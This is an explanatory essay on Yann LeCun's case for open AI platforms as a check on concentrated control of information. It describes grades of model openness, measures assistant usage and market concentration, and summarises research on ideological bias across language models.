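# Open AI platforms as a safeguard against concentrated control of information

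## The argument for open AI platforms and the terms it uses

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Every assistant is built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can serve as the base for many assistants and other products. Some developers keep their foundation models on their own computers and sell access. Others publish theirs, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy.

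A loose group of scientists, officials and companies, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, holds that societies need published foundation models as a safeguard. They argue that AI assistants are becoming the place people look things up, and that if a few firms own all the models behind these assistants, those firms gain influence over what populations read and hear. Critics answer that nobody can recall a model after its release and that, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, people can remove an open model's guardrails.

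### How an assistant comes to give an answer

When someone asks an AI assistant whether their city should close its centre to cars, much of the reply depends on the text the developer chose months earlier to train the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, developers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and feed the rest to a neural network, a web of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight, and anyone who has the model's weights can run the model and change it.

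In this first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). LeCun described the procedure in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Given the tokens w₁ … wₙ, the network computes a probability p(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) for every token that might follow. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write an answer, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. LeCun put the usual training text at about 10¹³ tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The arguments about cars in cities that the model treats as probable are the ones in its training text, although nobody specifies at this stage which views it should express.

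The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant, so the developer trains it further on desired behaviour. People write example answers for it to imitate, or they rate several of its answers. In the second case, a smaller network learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce answers that the smaller network scores highly. At this stage the developer and its raters decide, for example, whether the assistant gives an opinion on car bans or only lists considerations. Further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning, and outsiders who have the weights can do it too.

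Three more things affect the answer when someone uses an assistant. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's question. It is written by the assistant's operator, which may be a different company from the model's developer. An instruction to stay neutral on local politics changes the reply about cars immediately without changing the weights, and can be rewritten in minutes. The second is web search. Many assistants send a query to a search engine and add passages from the results to the model's input, so the answer also depends on the choice of search engine and sources. The third is the app. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Such a system may include a filter that blocks some questions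 or replies, and its designers decide how much of the sources the user sees.

A firm that rents access to someone else's model can write its own system prompt, pick its own sources and design its own app, but it can repeat the training on desired behaviour only as far as the owner allows. A group that holds the weights can redo everything after pre-training, the stage that accounts for most of the expense. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning can be far cheaper. According to the same report, some researchers have tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples of a stronger model's output. This difference in cost is what makes LeCun's proposal practical, but it may be narrowing. The report also finds that recent gains in capability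 have come increasingly from training after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and a group that wants its adapted assistant to keep up with the best has to pay for some of both.

### From paid access to open source

Openness comes in degrees because a developer can open or close each component separately, as the OECD points out in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. Four grades of openness cover most of the disputed cases.

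| Grade | What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proprietary model | Replies, through an app or a paid connection | Ask questions; build products on the developer's terms | GPT-5 |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, subject to conditions on use | Run and fine-tune the model within those conditions | Llama 2 |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights and the code to run them | Run, alter, share and sell it, without being able to check how the developer trained it | Qwen3-32B |
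| Open source | Weights, training code and a full account of the data | All of that, and also study the training and build an equivalent | OLMo, Pythia |

The term "open-weight" has a fairly exact meaning in technical work. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses it only for models whose developers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full description of the network's design, and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain the full probability distribution. Customers of a proprietary service usually see only the generated text.

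A company can publish a model's weights and still charge for hosting the model. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, publishes Qwen3-32B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and also charges customers to host it for them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses this arrangement as its main example. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without buying Alibaba's hosting service.

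The most influential standard for "open source" AI is the definition of the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long maintained the equivalent definition for ordinary software. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

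The definition does not require developers to release all their training data, and this is its most contested part. The Open Source Initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it wanted open source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law may permit training on records but forbid sharing them. Developers must share any data they legally can. They must also list public and purchasable data, say where to find them, and describe private data in enough detail that, for instance, a hospital could build a data set with the same structure from its own patients' records. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that opponents consider the data a model's true source code, because the weights are a statistical distillation of the data, and describes the disagreement as unresolved.

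When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and X's Grok failed because they lacked required components or came with incompatible terms. The Open Source Initiative calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a Swiss model that exceeds the definition's minimum requirements for data, since every training data set is public. Its makers release the weights and code under Apache 2.0, but users must accept an acceptable use policy on a form before downloading the model.

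Smith and colleagues warn of "open-washing", the practice of advertising a system as open while withholding what outsiders need to examine or rebuild it. The market has moved away from the strict standard. Models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

How much the difference between open-weight and open-source models matters for LeCun's argument depends on what the model is used for. A ministry that wants an assistant in its own language can use an open-weight model if the licence lets it alter the weights. A researcher who wants to find out why a model describes one religion more favourably than another also needs information about the training data. LeCun nearly always says "open source", but the uses he argues for are nearly always of the first kind.

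### LeCun's case in seven premises

Yann LeCun founded Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013 and was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to his biography at the computer-vision conference ECCV (2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company he founded to build AI that can predict events in the physical world.

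He made his fullest statement of the case on 23 June 2026, in a keynote at UN Open Source Week in New York. The United Nations published an automatic transcript. The steps below are his, with numbering added.

1. AI assistants will mediate most of people's access to information. LeCun thinks this has largely happened already: people with a question ask an assistant and no longer go to a library or a primary source. Smart glasses that hear and see what their wearer does will take the habit further.

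2. Every model is biased. "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system," he told the audience.

3. A handful of companies, on the West Coast of the United States and in China, supply the proprietary assistants.

4. If people's whole information diet, LeCun's phrase for everything a person takes in, passes through those few biased systems, the result endangers languages, cultures, the range of values and political opinions, democracy and human rights.

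5. People therefore need many different assistants, for the same reason that they need many different newspapers.

6. Most countries lack the money or the talent to train a competitive foundation model of their own. They need an open one that they can fine-tune for their own populations.

7. The danger of releasing such models openly is smaller than the danger of concentration. LeCun regards fears of bioweapons and cyberattacks as greatly overstated, and restriction of access as the real threat to democracy.

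From these he concludes that "the only way to get to that point is open source AI platforms".

The claim about bias (premise 2) matters more to the argument than its brevity suggests. If there were a neutral position, a regulator could require firms to correct slanted models towards it, and concentration would be tolerable. LeCun denies that such a position exists. In the interview with Fridman he said that "bias is in the eye of the beholder". He argued that training data carry the prejudices of the society that produced them, and that attempts to remove those prejudices offend somebody else. He also explained why large firms in particular cannot solve the problem, attributing it to their large and varied customer base rather than their engineers' politics. Such a firm has to avoid offending many people, so it tones down its product, but some group will find the result slanted whichever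 way the firm adjusts it.

The need for many assistants does not by itself show a need for open models. Several proprietary firms with different outlooks would also provide variety, as would one firm that let its customers tune its model freely. LeCun's answer is in the sixth premise, on cost. He argues that too few groups can train a base model for competition alone to produce the range of languages and values he wants, and that nobody should have to depend on an owner's permission to adapt a model. The strength of this answer depends on what owners permit and on how many firms and countries can train good models. LeCun himself told the UN audience that a number of countries can, with results that are good but not great.

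LeCun also said that in the end "people will just use the best system that's around", which is in tension with the hope for variety. If so, having many locally tuned assistants will not help a country whose citizens all prefer the same American one. He meant the remark as a reason for countries to pool their efforts, because he believes a jointly trained model could outperform the proprietary ones. The argument for open platforms therefore depends on their quality as well as their availability. The model he hopes for does not yet exist, and Project Tapestry is his attempt to train it across countries.

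The comparison of dangers (premise 7) depends on a judgement about what current models can do. LeCun argued in New York that language models almost never give out information that a textbook or library lacks, that having a recipe for a bioweapon is far from making one, and that defenders can use a model that finds security holes to close their own. In the same conversation he granted that these models are "intrinsically unsafe", because a user can always find a prompt that their makers did not foresee. He considers this acceptable because he thinks the models are not very smart. A reader who thinks they are smarter than that, or soon will be, can accept his first six premises and still reject the seventh.

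### What changed between 2024 and 2026

LeCun was already making nearly all of this argument in his 2024 interview with Fridman. They were discussing the uproar over Google's Gemini, which had produced images of a black George Washington and refused to depict the Tiananmen Square protests. LeCun said that the remedy for bias was variety and that open source made variety possible. He called concentration through proprietary systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". As examples of what open models allowed, he said the founder of the Indian company Infosys was funding a project to make Llama 2 speak all 22 of India's official languages, and a former colleague, Moustapha Cisse, wanted models in the languages of Senegal so that people with few doctors could get medical information. He also said the French government would not accept three American companies controlling what its citizens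 read.

In December 2024 he took the case to the UN Security Council. According to the record of its *9821st meeting* (2024), he put it more diplomatically there, without mentioning newspapers or stating flatly that every system is biased. He said that for assistants to represent all cultures, foundation models must be "free and open source", and many data centres around the world must train them together. He offered Llama as proof that the approach worked, citing 650 million downloads since the middle of 2023 and 85,000 published models derived from it. He asked governments to collect cultural material, provide supercomputers in several regions, and align their rules so that they do not hinder open models.

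The figures show that a great many people had adopted Llama, but they are less informative about open source. A month later in Davos, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, an interviewer pressed LeCun on how anyone could enforce Meta's rules for use after a release. He conceded that "technically those things are not really open source", since Meta attached restrictions. Llama 2 had already failed the Open Source Initiative's test.

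At Davos, LeCun also added China to his list of suppliers, having mentioned only the American West Coast to Fridman. The addition makes the third premise more accurate about who builds leading models, but it complicates the argument because Chinese laboratories now lead in open models, according to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* in its report on LeCun's appearance at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. Smith and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model, yet users found that the model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. An open model can therefore carry its makers' slant just as a closed one can, but openness gives others the chance to train that slant out or train in a different one.

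By 2026 LeCun had also lost Meta's backing. He told the UN audience that he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to take a large part in joint training and that this "didn't quite fly"; Meta has since become less open. His plan now relies on a confederation of institutions rather than a model that a company gives away. In 2024 he wanted governments to gather cultural material for a universal model, but in 2026 he proposed federated training, in which each participant keeps its data local and exchanges only model weights with the others. He also put AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run, adapt and govern its own AI systems, near the start of the speech.

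Part of the reason was that the United States had that month blocked foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that LeCun attacked the decision at VivaTech. Cultural narrowing is a slow danger and hard to measure, but the episode added a sudden one that any minister could understand, which is that a foreign government can cut off access to AI models. LeCun's tone towards opponents also hardened. At VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", though French Tech Journal's account cites no bill or filing for this charge.

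### The newspaper, the internet and the printing press

LeCun leans on three historical comparisons, and each supports a different part of the case.

LeCun supports his call for many assistants by comparing them with the press. He told Fridman that democracies protect a free and varied press rather than trying to produce a single unbiased newspaper. Readers who meet several slants can weigh them against each other, and science likewise advances through disagreement. This is a strong argument against relying on one source, but it supports his proposed remedy less well. Rival newspapers have separate owners, editors and reporters, whereas LeCun's assistants would all descend from one foundation model, which he calls a repository of all human knowledge. They would resemble newspapers that rewrite the copy of a single news agency. The analogy holds only if fine-tuning is deep enough to make the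 assistants independent, which is an empirical question, and if people consult more than one. Fridman raised a version of the second concern, suggesting that voters of the left and the right would each choose a model to their taste and grow further apart.

LeCun uses the history of the internet to argue that open platforms will win and that governments should speed up the process. Gupta reports in *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees* that LeCun had compared assistants to the internet as shared infrastructure in an earlier talk. In New York he told the history in more detail. A company that wanted a website in the late 1990s bought proprietary machines and operating systems from firms such as Sun Microsystems and Hewlett-Packard, but within a few years cheap standard hardware and open-source software had replaced them. Mobile networks then made the same shift. Buyers preferred the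 open product because it was cheaper, more secure and easier to move from one machine to another.

This prediction rests on past cases, which he has overstated. At the Security Council he claimed that infrastructure software platforms "always end up being open-source" and that mobile network software is entirely open source. Eighteen months later he acknowledged the iPhone as an exception. A deeper problem is cost. Volunteers with ordinary computers can improve an operating system line by line, but someone must spend an enormous sum on computing to create a foundation model before others can improve it. Even the Open Source Initiative writes of AI and software that "drawing comparisons between them is rarely productive". Where open software did prevail, control did not always spread. Smith and colleagues cite PyTorch, a widely used open toolkit for building models, as a case where the owner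 of an open platform shapes the methods and benchmarks of a whole field.

The comparison between AI and the printing press has changed purpose. In 2024 it was used to promise that AI would spread knowledge as print had and might bring a new age of enlightenment. In June 2026 LeCun used it against those who would restrict access. At VivaTech he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted printing, which nevertheless brought mass literacy and the end of feudalism, and in New York he likened limiting AI for the sake of security to "medieval obscurantism". The comparison is meant to support the seventh premise by shifting the burden of proof, since past guardians of public safety also had reasons for keeping a technology from the public, and people now think they were wrong.

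The parallel holds only if a language model spreads existing knowledge, as a press does, and LeCun says it does. But in the keynote he said models can invent new things "a little bit" in two fields, mathematics and computer programming, and cyberattacks also require programming. The analogy fits reading a model's output much better than it fits having a model act, because a press prints instructions and leaves the work to the reader, while an assistant that writes and runs code does some of the work itself.

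### Others who want open models

People who agree with LeCun's conclusion often reach it by another road, and their reasons differ in how much openness they call for.

At the UN event, Amandeep Singh Gill, the Under-Secretary-General who leads the organisation's work on digital technology, began with development, saying that an open model lets a researcher, a ministry or a start-up build on an existing foundation and counters concentration and stagnation. He also cautioned, as LeCun had not, that access alone does not give a country capability, and that without investment in skills, computing power and local innovation it will remain a consumer. Richardson (2026), in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, highlights the same point in her summary of the day. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone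 and Jamaica also spoke of becoming more than consumers, and that Alberto Gago, the head of Spain's AI supervision agency, spoke of societies, not "a few techno bros", deciding their technological future.

Sergio Gago, chief technology officer of the data company Cloudera, was concerned about losing access to AI systems. A supplier can raise its price, retire a model or withdraw a capability from a market, and a hospital or tax office that thought it had bought a technology may find that it only rented permission to use it. The model's opinions hardly matter to this concern. Published weights are not enough to address it, because an open model that runs on proprietary data formats and cloud interfaces is, he said, a locked system with "an open door painted into it". He proposed interchangeable parts at every level, which is also the kind of thing Cloudera's customers buy.

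*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models create problems for reliable research, and that the extra information providers publish generally does not resolve them. The Open Source Initiative starts from the freedoms of software users. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it includes among the benefits applications that reflect different languages, cultures and value systems.

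The investor Marc Andreessen based his case for openness on the pressures that large companies face. In a post that Fridman read out, he argued that activists, employees, regulators and lawyers would press any big firm until its AI was useless, and that only start-ups and open source could escape this. LeCun agreed with part of the argument. A start-up with a wholly proprietary model would address Andreessen's concern, but it would not help a government that wants to adapt the model itself.

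Companies that release models have commercial motives as well. LeCun told Fridman that Meta needed the technology for its own huge customer base anyway, so giving away the base model cost it little. He said outsiders would improve the platform and Meta could buy the applications that turned out well. This interest can change with the market, and a safeguard for democracy that depends on it lasts only as long as the business plan does. States also have strategic aims. Smith and colleagues mention the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats openness as a priority, and French public funding for scikit-learn, an open machine-learning library, in the name of competitiveness and digital sovereignty.

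LeCun also argues for openness on grounds that have little to do with culture or democracy. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he says research moves faster in the open because other people check results and build on them, and because good scientists avoid employers who forbid them to publish. He accepts that safety or geopolitics might justify a higher threshold for publishing work close to a finished product, though this would slow progress. This position is more moderate than the one he takes in speeches, where he says restriction belongs to the Middle Ages.

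Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spoke directly after him at the Security Council in 2024 and likewise warned that a few large corporations and select nations controlled much of the field. Instead of mentioning the open release of models, she asked governments to fund computing power, data and basic research in the public sector, and to set up a multilateral AI research institute.

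## Measuring how much people learn through AI assistants and how few firms supply them

Two of LeCun's premises can be measured directly. The first is that people get most of their information through AI assistants, and the third is that a handful of companies supply those assistants.

### Weekly users and monthly users

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September 2026, according to the company's own recap of its DevDay conference, cited in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) by the marketing agency Momentic. The number was 900 million in late February, CTV News reported. A month after DevDay, Google's parent company Alphabet announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

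The two totals aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's counts weekly users and Gemini's counts monthly users. If each of Gemini's billion monthly users opened the app once in a four-week month, on days spread evenly, its weekly count would be 250 million. If they all came back every week, it would be 1 billion. Alphabet gave no weekly or daily figure, so the true weekly number could be anywhere in that range. OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably much higher. Adding the two companies' figures would also double-count people who use both products.

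Comparing assistants on the same measure requires data from an outside firm. Similarweb, a web traffic firm, estimated that ChatGPT had 493 million unique visitors in September, Gemini 313 million and Anthropic's Claude 119 million, according to data Momentic published. These estimates leave out phone apps, so they undercount Gemini most, because much of its use is through Android and Google's other products.

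People are also using assistants more often. In the year to May 2026, generative AI sites averaged 9.5 billion visits a month from 655 million visitors, or between 14 and 15 visits each, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Visits grew by 70% over the year and visitors by 57%. The measurement firm Comscore found that 35% of desktop users and 29% of mobile users visited an assistant in June 2026, up from 25% and 12% in January 2025 (Keys, 2026).

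All these counts are limited as evidence for the first premise because a visit to fix a spreadsheet formula counts as much as a visit to ask what a new law says.

### Who gets news from an assistant

Surveys come closer to measuring what LeCun is talking about. For the Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford commissioned YouGov to survey almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. The chapter on assistants, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

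Far more people get news from older channels than from chatbots. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television, and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps. Adding chatbots to the social and video figure raises it only to 56%, so most people who get news from a chatbot also get some from social platforms.

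In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest, although use has grown fastest since 2025 among people aged 25 to 34. Differences between countries are just as important for LeCun's argument. The growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, while Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that use for news did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. People in these two rich countries have had easy access to chatbots from the start, so the flat figures give reason to doubt that the habit must keep spreading.

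How people use assistants for news may matter more than how many do. Among those who get news this way, 42% ask follow-up questions, which is the most common use, 35% ask for the latest news, and 33% ask the assistant to judge whether a news source is reliable. This last use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People who let an assistant decide which newspapers to believe give it influence over whether they trust reporting it did not write. The institute's survey thus supports part of LeCun's worry, even though few people get news from assistants.

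Low trust could slow the spread of chatbots as a news source. Only 20% of respondents trust news from chatbots, though the share is 44% among users and 17% among non-users. Using chatbots may lead people to trust them, or people may try them only if they already trust them.

News is only part of what people learn through AI assistants. People who never ask an assistant about politics may still ask it about a rash or a tenancy agreement. In an earlier six-country survey, the Reuters Institute found that weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, well above the share who use it for news. Even so, when the institute asked people who use chatbots for news why they do, only 24% said that a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. LeCun describes that behaviour as normal, but only a minority reported it even among these fairly keen users.

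### Summaries inside the search engine

Many people now read AI-written answers without opening an assistant. Google places a summary called an AI Overview above the links on many result pages and also offers AI Mode, a conversational search that users must switch to. Google counts over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode, according to PC Gamer's *'AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever'*.

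Comscore's panel of between 500,000 and 1 million people gives a better idea of how often the summaries appear. The share of Google desktop searches with an Overview rose from 25.8% in July 2025 to 39.4% in June 2026 (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*). Similarweb puts the American rate above 43%. It also finds that use of AI Mode levelled off and then fell slightly while Overviews kept climbing, and concludes that people accept AI more readily inside a tool they already use. For some searches about breaking news, Google shows publishers' stories instead of Overviews, and by March 2026 it had not launched Overviews in France.

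The effect on the original sites is harder to establish. Publishers fear that readers who find the answer on the results page will not click through. Google replies that searches are growing, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI features with the strongest growth in queries in five years, according to Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. As The Decoder points out, more searches do not mean more visits to websites. If queries rose by 10% and clicks per query fell by 20%, Google could truthfully report growth while sites lost 12% of their visits from Google. Visits from AI assistants do not make up for such losses, because they are still a small share of web traffic, according to Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*.

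Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click from an AI chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search and 17% for social media. But only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4% represents roughly four in ten of those users. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how diligent they are. Usage data suggest that people often have no source to click. Similarweb found citations in about 6.8% of American ChatGPT prompts in May 2026, up from 1.6% eleven months earlier. The rate was about 23% for travel and under 4% for professional services. Many prompts, such as requests to redraft an email, need no source, but LeCun's remark that people no longer go to the primary source fits these numbers better than it fits the survey answers.

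### Working out the concentration index

Competition authorities usually measure how few firms control a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in per cent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Because the shares are squared, large firms count for much more than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by H gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same H, which is easier to picture.

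Of all web visits to the seven largest assistants in October 2026, ChatGPT drew 56.6%, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, according to Momentic. The other four were far smaller, with 3.5% for DeepSeek, 1.9% for Grok, 0.8% for Perplexity and 0.7% for Microsoft Copilot. Therefore

H = 56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,968

This is as concentrated as a market shared equally by two and a half firms. ChatGPT alone accounts for four-fifths of the total.

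The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission treat a market that scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as highly concentrated. The 2010 version set the line at 2,500. The market for AI assistants scores far above both. The agencies use the threshold to screen mergers, and presume a merger in a highly concentrated market is harmful if it also adds more than 100 points to the index. A high score by itself breaks no law. Web search is even more concentrated than AI assistants. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, and that share alone adds about 8,100 points (90²) to the index.

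The index for assistants, calculated the same way, fell from 6,040 in February 2025, when ChatGPT had 76.5% of visits, to 3,839 in April 2026. It has risen slightly since then because Gemini lost share while ChatGPT and Claude gained.

The result also depends on what is counted. Comscore counts prompts, and for June 2026 it gave American shares of 50% for ChatGPT, 30% for Gemini and 11% for Claude, with four other assistants dividing the rest. Statcounter (2026) counts clicks from assistants to other websites, which favours assistants that show many links. The table shows the formula's results for both sets of shares and for several of Momentic's national figures.

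| What the shares count | Place and month (2026) | ChatGPT's share | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web visits | World, October | 56.6% | 3,968 |
| Web visits | United States, October | 62.9% | 4,458 |
| Web visits | United Kingdom, September | 68.2% | 5,030 |
| Web visits | Italy, September | 43.5% | 3,964 |
| Web visits | Russia, September | 43.6% | 3,158 |
| Prompts | United States, June | 50% | 3,540 to 3,600 |
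| Clicks to other sites | World, March | 78.2% | 6,252 |

Every row is above the older and more lenient threshold. Italy has a different leader, with Gemini slightly ahead, but its market is still concentrated because the two largest assistants together have 88% of visits. Russia has the lowest index because DeepSeek has nearly a third of visits.

ChatGPT had 64.5% of web visits in January 2026, but a smaller share of the app market on phones. Apptopia, a firm that tracks apps, put that share at 45.3% in early 2026, down from 69.1% in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

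### What the shares leave out

Momentic covers only general-purpose assistants with their own web address and at least about 50 million monthly visits. That excludes Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's apps, and the big Chinese-language assistants Doubao, Ernie and Qwen. DeepSeek's 73.2% share in China is therefore calculated without Doubao, which is larger there.

These omissions are unlikely to overturn the finding of high concentration worldwide, though they do make the exact figure unreliable. If the missing assistants had a fraction m of all use, every share in the list would shrink by the factor (1 − m), and its contribution to the index by (1 − m)². For the index to drop below 1,800, m would have to be about a third, split among a great many tiny firms. If one company supplied all the missing use, the index would not fall below about 2,840, whatever the value of m.

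Shares of assistants differ from shares of the foundation models behind them. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. Counting two firms with shares a and b as one raises the index by 2ab, so combining Microsoft with OpenAI adds 2 × 56.6 × 0.7, or 79 points. The true effect is probably larger, because most Copilot use takes place inside Windows and Office and isn't counted in web visits. Google's models process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API for software developers, more than four times the level of a year earlier, according to Rijo. People using those developers' products may not know that Google's model wrote the answer.

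Assistants and search are also merging. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke of "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes both as becoming one product with traditional search. Southern reports that one regular study of AI use no longer includes a comparison with search engines because the comparison can't be made reliably anymore. If AI Overviews count as an assistant, Google's share is much larger than 24.7%.

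Market shares can overstate a company's influence when people use several assistants. Comscore attributes part of ChatGPT's decline to consumers who try and adopt more than one tool. Someone who puts the same question to ChatGPT and Claude is less exposed to either company's slant and can easily stop using one of them. But people who use several assistants don't necessarily compare them, since they may use one for work and another for recipes.

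More fundamentally, economists designed the index to flag firms that might raise prices, and it contains no information about the viewpoints that concern LeCun. Six equal companies would score 1,667 and pass the American test even if they all trained on the same text and were based in the same place. The list of names is better evidence on the third premise than the index is. Of the seven assistants, DeepSeek is Chinese and the other six are American, and no European, Indian or African product is large enough to appear. LeCun's description of the suppliers is accurate for the assistants that most of the world uses, even though competition among those suppliers has grown.

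### The present and the forecast in the first premise

A modest version of the first premise is already true, since a large minority of people now routinely use AI to look things up. More than a billion people use assistants regularly, and Google puts an AI-written summary on about four in ten desktop searches in Comscore's panel. LeCun's stronger version, in which most of what people learn comes through assistants, is still a forecast, and it is far from true for news.

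The Digital News Report calls the rise in chatbot use for news "fast rather than explosive", in a passage quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Weekly use rose from 7% to 10% of respondents in a year. If it keeps rising by three percentage points a year, it will reach half of respondents in about 13 years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, to a little over 14% the following year, it will reach half in less than five. Two annual readings are too few to show which projection is right, and the flat British and American figures fit neither.

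People could come to learn widely through AI sooner in search than in chat assistants, because they see AI Overviews without changing any habit. The relevant market would then look more like web search, where one company already answers about nine in ten queries, than like the market in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compete.

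## Finding who can change or withdraw an assistant's answers

LeCun's second premise is that every model is biased, and his fourth is that a few biased systems endanger cultures, political opinion and democracy if most information passes through them. Both premises depend on what the people who run an assistant can do to its answers. They can affect the answers through the training data, the later training in desired behaviour, the system prompt, the material the assistant fetches, and access to the model itself. The table shows who controls each of these five.

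| Point of control | Proprietary model | Open-weight model on the operator's own computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Developer | Developer, though the operator can add text by fine-tuning |
| Later training | Developer, apart from any fine-tuning it sells | Developer first, then the operator |
| System prompt | Operator, within the developer's rules | Operator |
| Fetched material | Operator and its search supplier | Operator and its search supplier |
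| Access | Developer, operator, and any government with power over either | Operator and its own government |

Open weights matter most for later training and access. They make little difference to someone using an assistant that another party operates, because the operator still writes the assistant's instructions and chooses its sources.

### How 19 models describe political figures

The broadest evidence on bias comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). Earlier researchers mostly gave models political questionnaires, but a model's answers to these shift with the wording and the order of the options. Buyl and colleagues instead studied how models describe people. They asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant figures from recent history, all with Wikipedia summaries in the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese,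 English, French, Russian and Spanish). Six of the models came from American companies (including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Grok), four from China, three from Russia, two from France, two from the Gulf states, one from Germany and one from Israel.

The researchers first gave a model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without indicating that they were interested in opinions. They then pasted the reply into a new conversation with the same model and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1. They had also tagged each person they asked about with political positions from a list of 61, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. For each model in each language, they averaged the ratings of everyone who shared a tag, which gave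 61 numbers. Using principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the main lines of difference, they found that a single axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation.

The models' answers changed with the language of the question. When the researchers wrote in Chinese, the models were harsher on critics of China. In Russian they were kinder to figures sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union, and in English, French and Spanish they favoured advocates of human rights, equality and minorities. A model uses the same weights in every language, so the difference most likely comes from the text it was trained on in each one. This is the clearest sign in the study that training data affects answers, and the effect could have arisen without any developer intending it.

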